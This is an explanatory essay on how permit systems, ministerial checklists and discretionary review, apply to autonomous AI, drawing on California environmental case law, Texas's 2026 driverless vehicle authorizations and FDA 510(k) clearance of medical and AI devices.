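# Ministerial and discretionary approval for deploying autonomous AI

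## What a permit decides, and the choices in designing one

Ministerial approval and discretionary review are the two basic ways to decide a permit application. Under ministerial approval, the official must grant the permit once the application meets fixed criteria, whether or not the official thinks that wise. Under discretionary review, the official weighs the case and may approve it, refuse it or attach conditions. In American gun law, these are called shall-issue and may-issue. Governments have long used both for buildings, wells, medical devices and guns, and some now use them to control artificial intelligence systems that act without a person checking each decision.

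The systems that matter most here are driverless vehicles, medical systems that diagnose without a clinician, frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of current capability), and agents (programs that use frontier models to carry out long tasks on their own). Unlike a permit for a building or a well, a single approval for one of these systems can cover every copy. A permit for driving software, for example, may cover every car that runs it, so a fault that the official misses turns up across the whole fleet.

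### Permission in advance

A permit is an exception to a general prohibition, and an agency grants it in advance. American agencies at all levels issue millions of them, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Role of Permits in the Regulatory State*. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits between exemptions, which let people act without asking, and outright prohibitions. Their full definition also requires the grant to be based on a statute, reviewable by a court, and discretionary. The last requirement is a little awkward, since an official who must approve every qualifying applicant has no discretion. Whoever set the criteria, often someone else, has already exercised the judgement. In everyday use, "permit" covers both these automatic approvals and discretionary ones.

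Plenty of risky conduct needs no permit. A company can sell a kitchen knife without asking anyone for approval. If the handle snaps and cuts a customer, the customer can sue, and the company can recall the rest of the batch. Lawsuits and recalls come after a product has reached the public, and usually after someone has been hurt, though the prospect of a lawsuit also makes sellers careful beforehand.

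In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Steven Shavell (1984) named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk, whether the party at fault could pay for all the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI, these factors do not all favor the same approach. Developers generally know their own systems better than any official does, which is a reason to rely on liability. But a small company's agent could do damage far beyond what the company owns, and a victim may never find out whose agent it was. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell concluded that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. Permits can therefore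 be justified even if lawsuits are useful, and a country that adopts permits has no reason to abolish lawsuits.

### Four choices

Anyone who drafts a permit law has four things to settle. People mostly argue about the first, the standard of decision, which can be fixed criteria or judgement. Texas, for example, authorizes driverless vehicles on a fixed checklist. A criterion can also be resemblance to an earlier product. Under 510(k) clearance in the US, a maker can market a medical device by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally sold.

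Another design choice is what happens if the agency misses its deadline for a decision. The applicant may have to keep waiting, or the law may treat the agency's silence as a yes, which is called deemed approval. Biber and Ruhl describe a similar arrangement, the notice of intent, in which the applicant tells the agency what it plans to do and may start unless the agency moves to stop it.

The next choice is how long the permit lasts. A perpetual permit stays valid until the regulator suspends or revokes it, while an expiring permit ends on a set date unless the holder renews it. The choice largely determines whether the holder must apply to keep the permit or the regulator must notice a problem and start a case.

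That makes the fourth choice, how a permit can be withdrawn, more important than it looks. The law can let an official suspend a permit immediately or require a hearing first, and it can set broad or narrow grounds for doing so. Biber and Ruhl point out that a US agency must hold a public hearing before it revokes a general permit for filling wetlands under the Clean Water Act, but doesn't have to follow any procedure to let a permit under the same Act expire at its five-year limit.

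Each of these choices can be made independently of the others. Even with only two options for each, there are sixteen possible designs, and many of them exist. A car registration is ministerial and expires, while a skyscraper permit may take years of discretionary review and allows a building that lasts indefinitely. The combination affects how much the public relies on each safeguard. A minimal checklist is easier to defend if the permit expires after a year and the regulator can suspend it immediately. If the same checklist is combined with deemed approval, no expiry date and slow revocation, the public relies almost entirely on the applicant's own care for protection from a bad system.

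### How to tell which kind of approval it is

The difference between ministerial and discretionary approval is often a matter of degree, but California's courts have had to draw a line. Under the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), an agency must examine the environmental effects of a discretionary project before approving it, unless an exemption applies. Ministerial projects are exempt. Developers and their neighbours have therefore spent decades fighting over which projects count as ministerial, and these disputes have produced an unusually detailed test.

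California's guidelines define both kinds of approval. Section 15357, *Discretionary Project* in the California Code of Regulations, covers any project that "requires the exercise of judgment or deliberation" when the agency approves or disapproves it. The key question is whether the agency can use its subjective judgement to decide whether *and how* the project goes ahead. Section 15369, *Ministerial* in the same code, describes a decision with "little or no personal judgment by the public official as to the wisdom" of the project or the manner of carrying it out. The official applies fixed standards or objective measurements to the facts. Examples include dog licences and marriage licences. A building permit is also ministerial if the official may check only that the zoning allows the structure, the structure meets the building code's strength requirements, and the applicant has paid the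 fee.

In *Friends of Westwood, Inc. v. City of Los Angeles* (1987), Justice Johnson turned the definitions into a test courts could use, which lawyers now call the functional test. A developer wanted to build a 26-storey office tower. The city, which listed building permits as ministerial, issued one without an environmental study, and a neighbourhood group sued. Johnson reasoned that ministerial approvals are exempt from study because, if the official must issue the permit whatever a study finds, the study is a waste of money. The test is therefore whether the approval process lets the government shape the project in response to a concern that a study might raise. An approval is ministerial only when the applicant "can legally compel approval" without any design change that might reduce the harm.

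The tower was nowhere near the line. It had gone through a special check for major projects, which the city reserved for some 100 to 150 of the more than 40,000 building permits it considered each year. Staff could decide what counted as "adequate" access to the street. They could relax precise requirements of the code if they thought the change "slight". The site straddled two planning areas, one of which allowed far bulkier buildings than the other, and staff got round this by drawing an imaginary line through the tower and treating each side as a separate building. No court would have ordered them to draw it. (Strictly, the case was about a preliminary injunction, so the court found only a reasonable probability that the neighbours would win at trial.)

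The city also argued that staff training and internal guidelines had removed most of the discretion in practice. Johnson did not accept this. A standard makes a decision ministerial only if it binds the agency, and an agency is not bound by a standard that it wrote and can rewrite. It also doesn't matter whether staff use the discretion they have. By this reasoning, an AI regulator that published its own checklist but kept the right to depart from it would still be running discretionary review.

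An ordinance that contains both ministerial and discretionary decisions is harder to classify. Justice Corrigan (2020) dealt with one in *Protecting Our Water and Environmental etc. v. County of Stanislaus*. Stanislaus County required a permit for new water wells and took many of its standards from a state bulletin. Except for wells covered by a separate groundwater ordinance, it treated every permit as ministerial unless the applicant wanted a variance, an exception to the rules. The dispute centered on the bulletin's Standard 8.A, which requires a well to be "an adequate horizontal distance" from sources of contamination. The bulletin lists distances of 50 feet from a sewer line, 100 from a watertight septic tank, and 150 from a cesspool. Corrigan wrote that the county's position would have been much stronger if those figures had been the only criteria. But the bulletin also states that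 no set distance suits all conditions, and it lets the official require more or accept less.

The trial court had found all of these permits ministerial and the Court of Appeal had found all of them discretionary, but the state's Supreme Court rejected both views. Where a septic tank lies near the proposed well, the official may have to judge whether the distance is safe, and that permit is discretionary. Where nobody identifies a source of contamination, Standard 8.A does not apply and the permit may well be ministerial. The county could therefore classify its permits one at a time, but not as a group. It objected that its officials could do little except move the well, and had no power under the ordinance over pesticides or the depletion of groundwater. Corrigan replied that these limits did not leave the officials powerless. The court also rejected the county's last complaint, about cost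 and delay, partly because a discretionary permit does not always need a full environmental report.

Courts have found other permits ministerial. The California Court of Appeal (2017) upheld a vineyard permit as ministerial because the ordinance's some discretionary terms had no real bearing on that vineyard. The California Court of Appeal (2020) reached the same result for new oil wells in a field whose own rules fixed the technical specifications. The Stanislaus ruling is still in use. CEQA Developments' *First District Affirms Judgment Voiding Class 7 and 8 and Common Sense* (2026) describes an appeal court quoting it in a dispute over Sonoma County's well ordinance.

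The test should be applied elsewhere with caution. California courts resolve doubts in favour of "discretionary" because they read the Act to protect the environment as fully as its words allow. Johnson noted that the law on when officials are liable for their mistakes draws the line between ministerial and discretionary acts differently. Even the environmental cases differ somewhat on whether the power only to delay a project counts as discretion. The part worth borrowing for AI is the central question of whether the official could do anything about a danger if the evidence showed one.

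### When a fixed list is worth writing

The choice between fixed criteria and judgement also affects cost. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when a law's content is decided. A rule's content is decided in advance ("at least 100 feet"), while a standard's is decided when someone applies it ("an adequate distance"). Rules typically cost more to create, because someone has to investigate the matter and fix the number, while standards cost more to apply, because someone has to investigate each time.

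The number of applications therefore matters a great deal. Suppose a proper checklist costs $2 million more to write than a vague standard and saves $50,000 on each application. It would break even at the fortieth application. That number is easy to reach for dog licences but hard for frontier models, which only a handful of companies train, and harder still if the checklist goes out of date before then.

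Kaplow had a second argument for rules: people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily work out what it requires. A permit system weakens this argument a little, because the applicant gets an answer before deployment under either a rule or a standard, but that answer comes after the applicant has designed and built the system. Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A checklist, for example, can have three items or three hundred. A short one takes less work but fits individual cases less well, so it stops some harmless systems and passes some dangerous ones.

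Biber and Ruhl ask whether an agency should write one permit for a whole class of activity or one for each applicant. With a general permit, the agency does most of its analysis once, in advance, and anyone who meets the terms may go ahead, sometimes without even notifying the agency. With a specific permit, the applicant submits a detailed application, the agency investigates, the two sides negotiate terms, the public may comment and a court may review the outcome. A general permit closely resembles ministerial approval, but ministerial approval can still require individual applications, as it does for marriage licences.

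Biber and Ruhl's default rule depends on how much harm an activity risks and how much its instances vary. They recommend a general permit if both are low, a specific permit if both are high, and something in between in mixed cases. Other considerations can shift the choice towards a general permit, such as the burden on small firms, which feel the fixed costs of paperwork most, or the absence of any need for new information. Political resistance can also do so, though Biber and Ruhl warn against relying on it alone. The Administrative Conference of the United States gave federal agencies broadly similar advice in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2015). Like Biber and Ruhl, it considers an activity's cumulative harm as well as the harm of each instance, which is the right approach for software that runs in thousands of copies.

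Frontier models score high on harm and variance, at least while each generation can do things the last could not, so they would need specific permits by default. Driverless vehicles are a more mixed case because one company's cars are nearly identical, but its system may differ greatly from a rival's. That suggests a specific review of each company's system, then general permission for every car that runs it.

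Sapp, Lipscomb and Burdette (2016), in *General Permits*, accept the theory behind general permits but say that environmental agencies, including the US Army Corps of Engineers, often abuse them in practice. The law professor Richard Epstein had earlier attacked regulatory permitting from the opposite side, calling it a "racket" because an agency that can forbid an activity can also demand things in return for allowing it. In the longer, original version of their article, Biber and Ruhl (2014) concede that this power is vast and open to abuse, but they call most of the rest of Epstein's critique a caricature and propose general permits as a partial remedy.

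### What it takes to stop a hazard

A permit system can fail through false approval, which lets a harmful system through, or false refusal, which keeps out or delays an acceptable one. False refusals are harder to see because a product that never reaches the market produces no accident reports. In *Development Projects and EIR's*, Benjamin Reznik (1989) complained that after the Westwood decision, opponents of building in Los Angeles had begun using environmental reports to defeat projects, even a carwash. Reznik was a land-use lawyer and not a neutral observer, but the mechanism he described is plausible, since any process that lets an official respond to real concerns also lets opponents raise spurious ones.

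A permit can stop a hazard only if the criteria cover it, the applicant's evidence reveals it, and the official is allowed to act on it and has time to do so before the permit takes effect.

The California cases include examples of the first three conditions failing. The well ordinance in Stanislaus did not deal with groundwater depletion, so a well that would drain the aquifer could meet every standard in it. An unmapped septic tank will not appear in the file, so the official will not use the power to judge its distance from the well. In another case that Corrigan cited, a city could review how a building looked but had no authority over its environmental effects. Deemed approval puts another condition, time, at risk.

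Under ministerial approval, the first and third conditions are nearly the same, because the official can act on a danger only if an item on the list mentions it. If an application shows that a vehicle's sensors fail in heavy rain but the list has no item about rain, the vehicle still gets its permit. Self-certification, where the regulator accepts the applicant's signed statement in place of a test, makes the second condition harder to meet, because the evidence can reveal only what the applicant knows and is willing to admit.

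Every condition must hold for a hazard to be stopped, so the share of hazards stopped is the share that the criteria cover, times the share of those that the evidence reveals, and so on. The table uses invented figures to follow 100 applications, 10 of them hazardous, through three permit designs.

| | Fixed checklist | Case-by-case review with deemed approval | Case-by-case review with no deadline |
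|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous applications | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Criteria cover the hazard | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Evidence also reveals it | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Official may also act on it | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| There is also time (hazards stopped) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| False approvals | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| False refusals, among 90 acceptable systems | 2 | 15 | 25 |

In the first column, better testing would help, but even with perfect evidence no more than 6 hazards could be stopped, because the list doesn't cover the other 4. In the second column, the criteria cover every hazard, and those that are missed are missed because of thin evidence and the deadline.

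The bottom row shows the downside of stopping more hazards. Moving from the checklist to review with a deadline stops one more hazard but wrongly holds up 13 more acceptable systems. Dropping the deadline stops another two hazards and holds up 10 more acceptable systems. Whether either trade is worth making depends on the hazard. Delaying 13 products is a lot to accept to avoid one faulty delivery robot, but not much to avoid one model that would help somebody build a weapon. A large number of false refusals also doesn't prove that the reviewers are bad at their job, because hazardous systems are rare. In the second column, reviewers are wrong about one acceptable system in six, yet they hold up three acceptable systems for every hazardous one they stop.

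## Approval on a fixed checklist: driverless vehicles in Texas

Before 2026, a company could run driverless taxis or trucks in Texas without state approval. The vehicles had to meet some conditions, such as having insurance and a recording device, but no agency checked this before they went out. In 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* added a permit requirement, which is about as clear a case of ministerial approval as exists for autonomous AI. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles has enforced it since 28 May 2026.

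The bill that created the permit was originally about trucking. According to the Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the sponsor wanted to let trucking companies use safety equipment without the risk that their independent contractors would legally become employees. The House added the driverless rules by amendment on third reading, and the Senate accepted them by 30 votes to 1. The sponsor's statement of purpose never mentions driverless vehicles, so it doesn't help determine which dangers the permit should prevent.

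### What a company has to submit

In Texas, a company needs a permit, called an authorization, to carry passengers or goods commercially with no human driver in the vehicle. Taxis and trucks use the same form. A remote supervisor doesn't count as a driver, and private owners are exempt. The law applies to vehicles that can do all of the driving themselves, either in certain conditions (Level 4 on the industry's scale of automation) or everywhere (Level 5). Mogg (2026), in *Texas Roads Have Become The Testing Ground For Driverless Semi Trucks*, reported that some semi-trucks in Texas already run with no backup driver.

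Section 545.456 of the state's Transportation Code sets out what the applicant must provide:

- its contact details and a description of each vehicle
- a written statement on six points, from either the applicant or the manufacturer
- a certification that the Department of Public Safety has received a plan for emergency crews, covering how to reach a support specialist, how to move and tow the vehicle, and how to tell whether it is driving itself.

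The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Chapter 220, Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025) limits the vehicle description to identification number, year, make and model. Companies apply online for free. Once staff have verified that the application complies with the rules, the department "shall approve the application and issue a unique operating number". The authorization has no end date. Under the functional test from the Westwood case, this approval is clearly ministerial, because an applicant with a complete form can legally compel it.

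### What staff check and what they take on trust

The six statements differ a great deal in how easily anyone could check them.

| The applicant states that each vehicle | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| is registered and titled in Texas | The department's own records |
| has the legally required insurance or self-insurance | The policy, or proof of funds |
| has a recording device installed by the manufacturer | An inspection, or the vehicle's specification |
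| has a driving system that complies with federal law, including vehicle safety standards | The manufacturer's technical data |
| can obey Texas traffic law | Driving tests, and records of crashes and violations |
| can reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop, if the driving system fails | Tests in which engineers make the system fail |

A clerk could check the first two items from documents. The last two need engineers, and the middle two fall in between. But the rules don't require applicants to submit any of the evidence in the right-hand column, not even an insurance policy.

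Staff can use the company's state file number to help confirm who is applying, and they can ask for proof that the person signing has authority to do so. They can also compare the vehicle details with the matching fields on the state's title and registration form. For everything else, the department relies on a signature. It doesn't judge the emergency plan, since the applicant only has to certify that another department has received it.

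Commenters asked the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to require more when it consulted on the rules. One member of the public wanted driverless cars to pass a driving test. Dallas wanted crash histories. Austin wanted companies to disclose the level of automation, and to report the removal of a vehicle's human controls or any major change in the conditions it could handle. The department replied to each that it had no authority to require this. According to its *Proposed and Adopted Rules*, it has since created an advisory committee on automated vehicles, but the committee can't add to the checklist, which the legislature wrote.

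McGinty (2025), in *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session*, estimated that the department would spend a one-time $195,000 on programming and about $76,000 a year on hearings, assuming seven disputed enforcement cases annually. The estimate includes no money for engineers or application reviewers. Existing staff may do some of this work, but nobody seems to have planned for technical review.

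### Self-certification, twice over

Federal vehicle safety regulation used this method before Texas did. The regulator, NHTSA, sets performance standards, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet them, and the agency investigates vehicles that appear not to. Self-certification is reasonable for a requirement like stopping distance, which is a number that anyone with the car and a test track can measure later, but there is no such number for "capable of obeying traffic law."

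The Texas statement about federal law therefore rests on a second self-certification, which NHTSA can question after a vehicle enters service. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with its Cybercab, a two-seat taxi, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit of the car's certification the next day. The audit covers about 1,000 vehicles with no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Opens Probe Into Nearly 1,000 Tesla Cybercabs* (2026). Among other things, NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla decided for itself that some federal requirements don't apply to such a car.

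An audit does not establish a violation, and Tesla may turn out to be right. But the Texas process has no step where this doubt would delay an application, because the official needs only the signed statement.

Even a clean audit would show little about how well the car drives. Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026) reported that when NHTSA decides whether to exempt a vehicle from the federal standards, it must look narrowly at the vehicle's performance, not at the overall safety of the self-driving technology. Rob Grant, a former executive at several self-driving companies, told Axios that this would make it easier for Tesla to self-certify. A true statement of federal compliance is therefore mostly evidence about the car itself. Assurance about the driving has to come from the statement about traffic law, and Texas doesn't test the driving.

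### What the register shows

The department publishes a register of authorized companies and their vehicles. On the first day of enforcement, it listed 577 vehicles from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, and 42 from Tesla, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Avride, another robotaxi company, was second with 317, according to the Serbian news item *Waymo dominira registracijama vozila* (2026). This was the first official count of Tesla's fleet, almost a year after its service began.

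The number of registered vehicles has since changed quickly. Tesla added 201 vehicles on 17 November, which brought its total to 1,507, compared with Waymo's 1,321, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Just over half of Tesla's vehicles were Cybercabs. Tesla then registered another 285 Cybercabs on Thanksgiving, which brought that model's total to 1,107, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Cybercab得州注册量突破1000辆，感恩节单日注册285辆创纪录* (2026).

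Tesla's listed fleet grew about 36-fold in under six months, and the department did not have to make a new decision about the added vehicles. According to the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, companies add and delete vehicles themselves once they hold an authorization. The figures may include vehicles that are not yet carrying passengers. In mid-November, the public could ride in a Cybercab only in Austin.

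Refusals and complaints are harder to follow because the department's program page gives no count of either. A refusal would reveal little anyway, since it could only mean that the application didn't comply with the rules, not that the vehicle was dangerous. Complaints could reveal more, but the department says it is unlikely to act on one unless the vehicle's operation could cause serious bodily injury or death. A car that repeatedly blocks a junction would probably fall below that threshold. In August, the Reason Foundation's *Texas should collect more data before evaluating its autonomous vehicle program* (2026) advised a state senate committee that three months was too short to judge the program, and that the department's reviews of serious complaints would be particularly valuable evidence. That seems right, though the reviews would need to be published.

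### The case for the checklist

The application is so short that staff have little to review, which limits delay. If driverless vehicles crash less often than people do, every month of delay means deaths that could have been prevented, and a long review would be a serious false refusal. The governor's office was more concerned about competition. Gunnels (2025), in *Proposed Title 43 Texas Administrative Code Sections 220.23, 220.26, and 220.30*, noted that application requirements can keep companies out of a market, and that the department had reviewed its other licences to avoid asking for unnecessary information. He called the signature a "minimal burden". Lyft, an industry association and two developers of driverless trucks supported the rules.

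Rivals also get equal treatment under a fixed list. Waymo and Tesla compete for the same passengers in the same cities, and an official with discretion could delay one company's application as a favour to the other. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this from caution. Under the Texas rules, such a delay would be illegal. The list also removes the bargaining power that Epstein complained about. Cities can't add their own rules, so one authorization covers the whole state.

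I think the favouritism argument is the strongest of these, though it is an argument for fixed criteria and not for weak ones.

Because there is no driver to ticket, the law also directs citations for traffic violations to the authorization holder, a company that police can look up in the register. This is an improvement on what came before. But a discretionary permit could also have a public register and a named holder, so neither is a reason to prefer the checklist.

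### Would it stop a dangerous vehicle?

ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described two incidents that happened before Texas began enforcing the law. In March 2026, a Waymo car tried to enter a Houston highway lane the wrong way. In April, another drove into floodwater, and Waymo issued a recall afterward.

The Texas criteria cover more than their length suggests. The statement about traffic law covers the wrong-way car and most other driving faults that might worry a reviewer. The safe-stop statement may not cover the floodwater car, because it applies when the driving system fails and can no longer drive, and this system may have been working normally but misjudged the water. There is a similar gap for emergencies. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) linked the new rules to robotaxis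 that had blocked first responders, but the required plan explains how crews should deal with the vehicle and doesn't have to show that the vehicle will keep out of their way.

The design fails mostly on evidence. Waymo could have signed all six statements in good faith before either incident. Loose wording made some of the Stanislaus well permits discretionary. The Texas wording is at least as loose, but approval stays ministerial because the applicant judges whether it meets the requirements.

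An official who had seen a video of the wrong-way car would still have to approve a complete application. When the department suspects a safety problem with an authorized vehicle, it can demand updated versions of the same contact details, vehicle descriptions and signed statements within five days. Taking a dangerous vehicle off the road requires a separate procedure.

The bill sets no deadline after which an application counts as approved if the state has not responded, so timing is less of a problem at the initial approval than afterward. Companies have 30 days to report an added vehicle, so on a literal reading a car could be carrying passengers before it appears in the register. A software update could also change how every car in a fleet drives without changing its identification number, year, make or model. The company would have to update its paperwork only if the change affected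 one of the signed statements or the emergency plan.

Most of this could be fixed without giving officials any discretion. The legislature could keep the words "shall approve" but replace the signed statement about safe stops with a certificate from an independent test laboratory. Staff would still only check that the certificate was included. Writing the test would be expensive, but one test could cover thousands of cars.

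### What a false statement would cost

Under the bill, operating commercially without an authorization, or without having filed the emergency plan, is a Class B misdemeanor, and each day counts as a separate offence. But a company that made a false statement to get its authorization still has one, so it is not operating without one, and the bill names no penalty for the false statement itself. A prosecutor might argue that the offence also covers vehicles that don't meet the six conditions, since the provision mentions them in passing, but this is far from clear.

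The department can suspend an authorization immediately if the holder fails to update its documents or ignores a request for current ones. It must lift the suspension promptly once it receives them. This penalizes missing documents more than untrue ones. The department says it requires signatures so that the statements are "accurate, authorized, and enforceable", but a signature can do much more to show that a statement is authorized than that it is accurate.

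Texas's general laws on fraud may still apply, and a lawyer for an injured passenger would presumably show the signed statement to a jury. Either case would have to deal with the word "capable", because a car that ran a red light may still have been capable of stopping at it. The threat of a lawsuit also depends on how much the company has to lose, as Shavell pointed out. A start-up with one truck and the minimum insurance signs the same six statements as Waymo, which has a very rich parent, but the start-up has much less to lose.

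## Approval by similarity to an earlier product: medical devices and medical AI

In the United States, a company can usually get permission to sell a new hip implant, or a program that reads X-rays, by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate, rather than by proving its safety independently. This process is called 510(k) clearance, after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Unlike officials in Texas, FDA reviewers read evidence, but mostly to decide how closely the new product resembles the predicate.

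Nearly all medical AI has reached the US market this way. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counted 1,614 AI devices on the FDA's list, 1,553 of them (96%) with 510(k) clearance.

### The steps of a 510(k)

Since 1976, US law has sorted medical devices into three classes by how much control they need. Class I devices need only general rules, such as registration and good manufacturing practice, and most are exempt from 510(k) premarket notification. Class II devices also need special controls, requirements written for one type of device. Class III devices usually need premarket approval, the most demanding route. A new type of device starts in Class III automatically. A maker can move it to a lower class by showing that it is equivalent to a device already in that class, called the predicate. The new device then falls under the same rules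 as the predicate.

FDA's *The 510(k) Program* (2014), a guidance document for reviewers and companies, sets out the decision as a series of questions:

1. Is there a legally marketed predicate?
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use?
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design and energy source?
4. If not, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness?
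5. If they don't, are the test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective?

The applicant chooses the predicate, which can be any legally marketed Class I or Class II device, however old, unless the FDA itself took it off the market or a court found it adulterated or misbranded. An applicant can also use several predicates. For example, the applicant for a new dialysis catheter may compare its tip to one predicate and its external section to another, provided that both predicates have the same intended use as the new catheter. But an applicant can't use a "split predicate", the FDA's term for taking the intended use from one device and the technology from another device with a different use.

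Intended use is a broad category. A plate for mending the middle of a long bone and a plate for mending its ends both count as devices for fixing long bones. The reviewer has to decide when a change goes too far for a comparison to be useful. In one of the FDA's examples, the predicate treats external injuries and the new device goes inside a body cavity, which creates a risk of infection that nobody considered for the predicate. In another, the maker of a device cleared for destroying heart tissue wants to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The device is much the same, but the treatment needs a long and complicated pattern of scars, with new risks to the heart, so the maker has to seek premarket approval.

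Differences in technology get similar treatment. Devices are rarely identical, and most differences don't rule out substantial equivalence. For example, a new knee implant might have a coating that no earlier knee implant has used. Reviewers would want to know whether the body tolerates the coating and whether the implant stays fixed to the bone. Both questions also applied to the old coating, so the review moves on to the test results. But if a laser for dissecting embryos is compared with a mechanical cutter, it raises a new question about how heat affects the embryo, and the reviewer must find it not substantially equivalent.

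Reviewers first consider a written description, then laboratory tests, then animal studies, and they ask for clinical data only if the rest isn't enough. In 2014, the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of its 510(k) reviews. One reason is that, when two devices differ in technology, the law allows the FDA to request only the minimum information necessary to decide whether they are equivalent.

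An applicant rejected for lack of data can submit more, but more data won't help if the device has no suitable predicate, has a new intended use or raises a new safety question. The applicant then needs a different route to approval. According to the FDA, a new intended use accounts for about 10% of its findings of non-equivalence, and reviewers rarely reject a device because its technology raises new safety questions.

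### Judgement about a comparison

Under the functional test from the Westwood case, a 510(k) clearance would look discretionary, since a reviewer who is worried about a new coating can demand tests and refuse clearance if the results are bad. It isn't ministerial in the way a Texas authorization is, because a clerk couldn't decide whether a laser raises a "different question" from a blade, and an applicant can't compel clearance by completing a form.

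The reviewer has much less freedom to refuse a new device over a hazard it shares with its predicate. For example, an old and a new insulin pump might both have alarms too quiet to wake a sleeping patient. If the new pump's alarm is quieter than the old one's, the reviewer has a good reason to refuse it. If the alarms are equally quiet, the new pump meets the legal standard because it is as safe as the old one. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court described the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety". It noted that a 510(k) review took an average of 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for premarket approval.

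The FDA objects to the idea that safety plays no part. Its reviewers rely partly on an earlier decision that the predicate's class has enough controls to give a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. If reports of injuries accumulate, the agency can also change the evidence it expects for a whole type of device, or write new special controls. It can therefore address the quiet alarms, but only through the rules for insulin pumps. A reviewer handling a single application can't easily do it alone.

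Comparison has a practical advantage over both a checklist and open review. There are thousands of types of medical device, and writing a checklist for each would take a lot of work. Under 510(k), the earlier product serves as the standard, so nobody has to write one. New companies also benefit from what the FDA has already learned about older products. The drawback is that a poor earlier product sets a low standard for new devices.

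### From a notice to an order

Under the 1976 law, 510(k) required a maker to notify the FDA at least 90 days before selling a new device, but it didn't require the FDA to reply. As written, the statute allowed a maker that had heard nothing after 90 days to start selling. This made 510(k) less than a full permit and close to the notice of intent that Biber and Ruhl describe.

The Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990 changed this. It wrote the FDA's existing method of comparison into the statute and defined a substantially equivalent device as one that the agency "by order has found" to be equivalent. The 90-day notice is still in the law, but a maker can't sell the device until the FDA issues that order. If the FDA is late, the maker has to wait, as a drug company does when its review runs late.

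The change matters most when the agency is short of staff. A backlog would have let devices onto the market without review under the original text, but under the 1990 text it keeps them off. With this change, Congress made delay harm makers and patients waiting for a good device, rather than patients who might receive a bad one. A cleared device has no renewal date.

### Devices with no predicate

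Before 1997, a new device with no comparable earlier product stayed in Class III unless the FDA reclassified it, even if its risk was small. That year, Congress created De Novo classification for such devices if their risk is low or moderate. The maker has to show that general controls, with special controls if needed, give a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. At first, a maker had to submit a 510(k) and fail before it could apply for De Novo classification, but since 2012 it can apply directly.

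Premarket approval is for high-risk devices, including many that keep patients alive. The maker must show that the device is safe and effective independently of any other product, normally with clinical evidence. But Rita Redberg, a cardiologist, told UCSF (2013) that even premarket approval "doesn't always mean" that a device has gone through randomized trials.

| | 510(k) clearance | De Novo classification | Premarket approval |
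|---|---|---|---|
| Typical device | Low or moderate risk, with a predicate | Low or moderate risk, with no predicate | High risk |
| What the maker must show | Equivalence to the predicate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness under the controls for its class | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness from its own evidence |
| Can a later 510(k) use it as a predicate? | Yes | Yes | No |
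| AI devices on the FDA's list, September 2026 | 1,553 | 40 | 21 |

A De Novo grant lets one product onto the market and gives every later maker something to compare their own product with. A mistake in the grant can therefore spread to competitors' products, whereas a mistake in a premarket approval is limited to one device and its later versions.

### Ninety-five devices behind one hip

Approval by equivalence works well for one step. Device B may be very similar to device A, and device C to device B, but C can still be quite different from A. The reviewer of C only has to compare it with B.

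Suppose that 3% of patients with a certain hip implant need it replaced within five years. Each new version passes if it isn't measurably worse than the last, and the tests are too crude to pick up an increase of one percentage point. If every version is one point worse, the tenth has a failure rate of 13%, and every reviewer along the way made a defensible decision. (The figures are invented. Statisticians call a similar drift in drug trials "biocreep".)

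The best-known real case is the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. As the metal ball and cup rubbed together, they could shed particles that damaged the surrounding tissue. DePuy recalled the implant in August 2010, after data from the joint registry for England and Wales showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. DePuy had sold about 93,000 units of the ASR XL and a related implant worldwide.

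Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced the ASR XL back through its predicates, then through the predicates of those predicates, and found 95 different devices. The ancestry branches because a maker could claim equivalence to parts of earlier devices as well as to whole ones. They noted that, in general, many predicates "have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness", and that some are no longer in use because patients did badly with them.

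Devices on the market before 1976 never went through the new review, but their makers could go on selling them, and other makers could use them as predicates. If a hip implant was cleared through a chain of comparisons that leads back only to such devices, it may be that nobody ever asked whether that kind of hip was a good idea. That possibility undermines the FDA's main defence of comparison, which is that somebody has already established that the predicate is safe enough.

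Another gap in the law made this case worse. Some devices sold before 1976 were in Class III, the class Congress considered risky enough to need premarket approval. They and their equivalents could still use 510(k) until the FDA formally called for premarket approval applications. Metal-on-metal hips were in this group, and the FDA did not require premarket approval for them until 2016, forty years after the law and six years after the recall.

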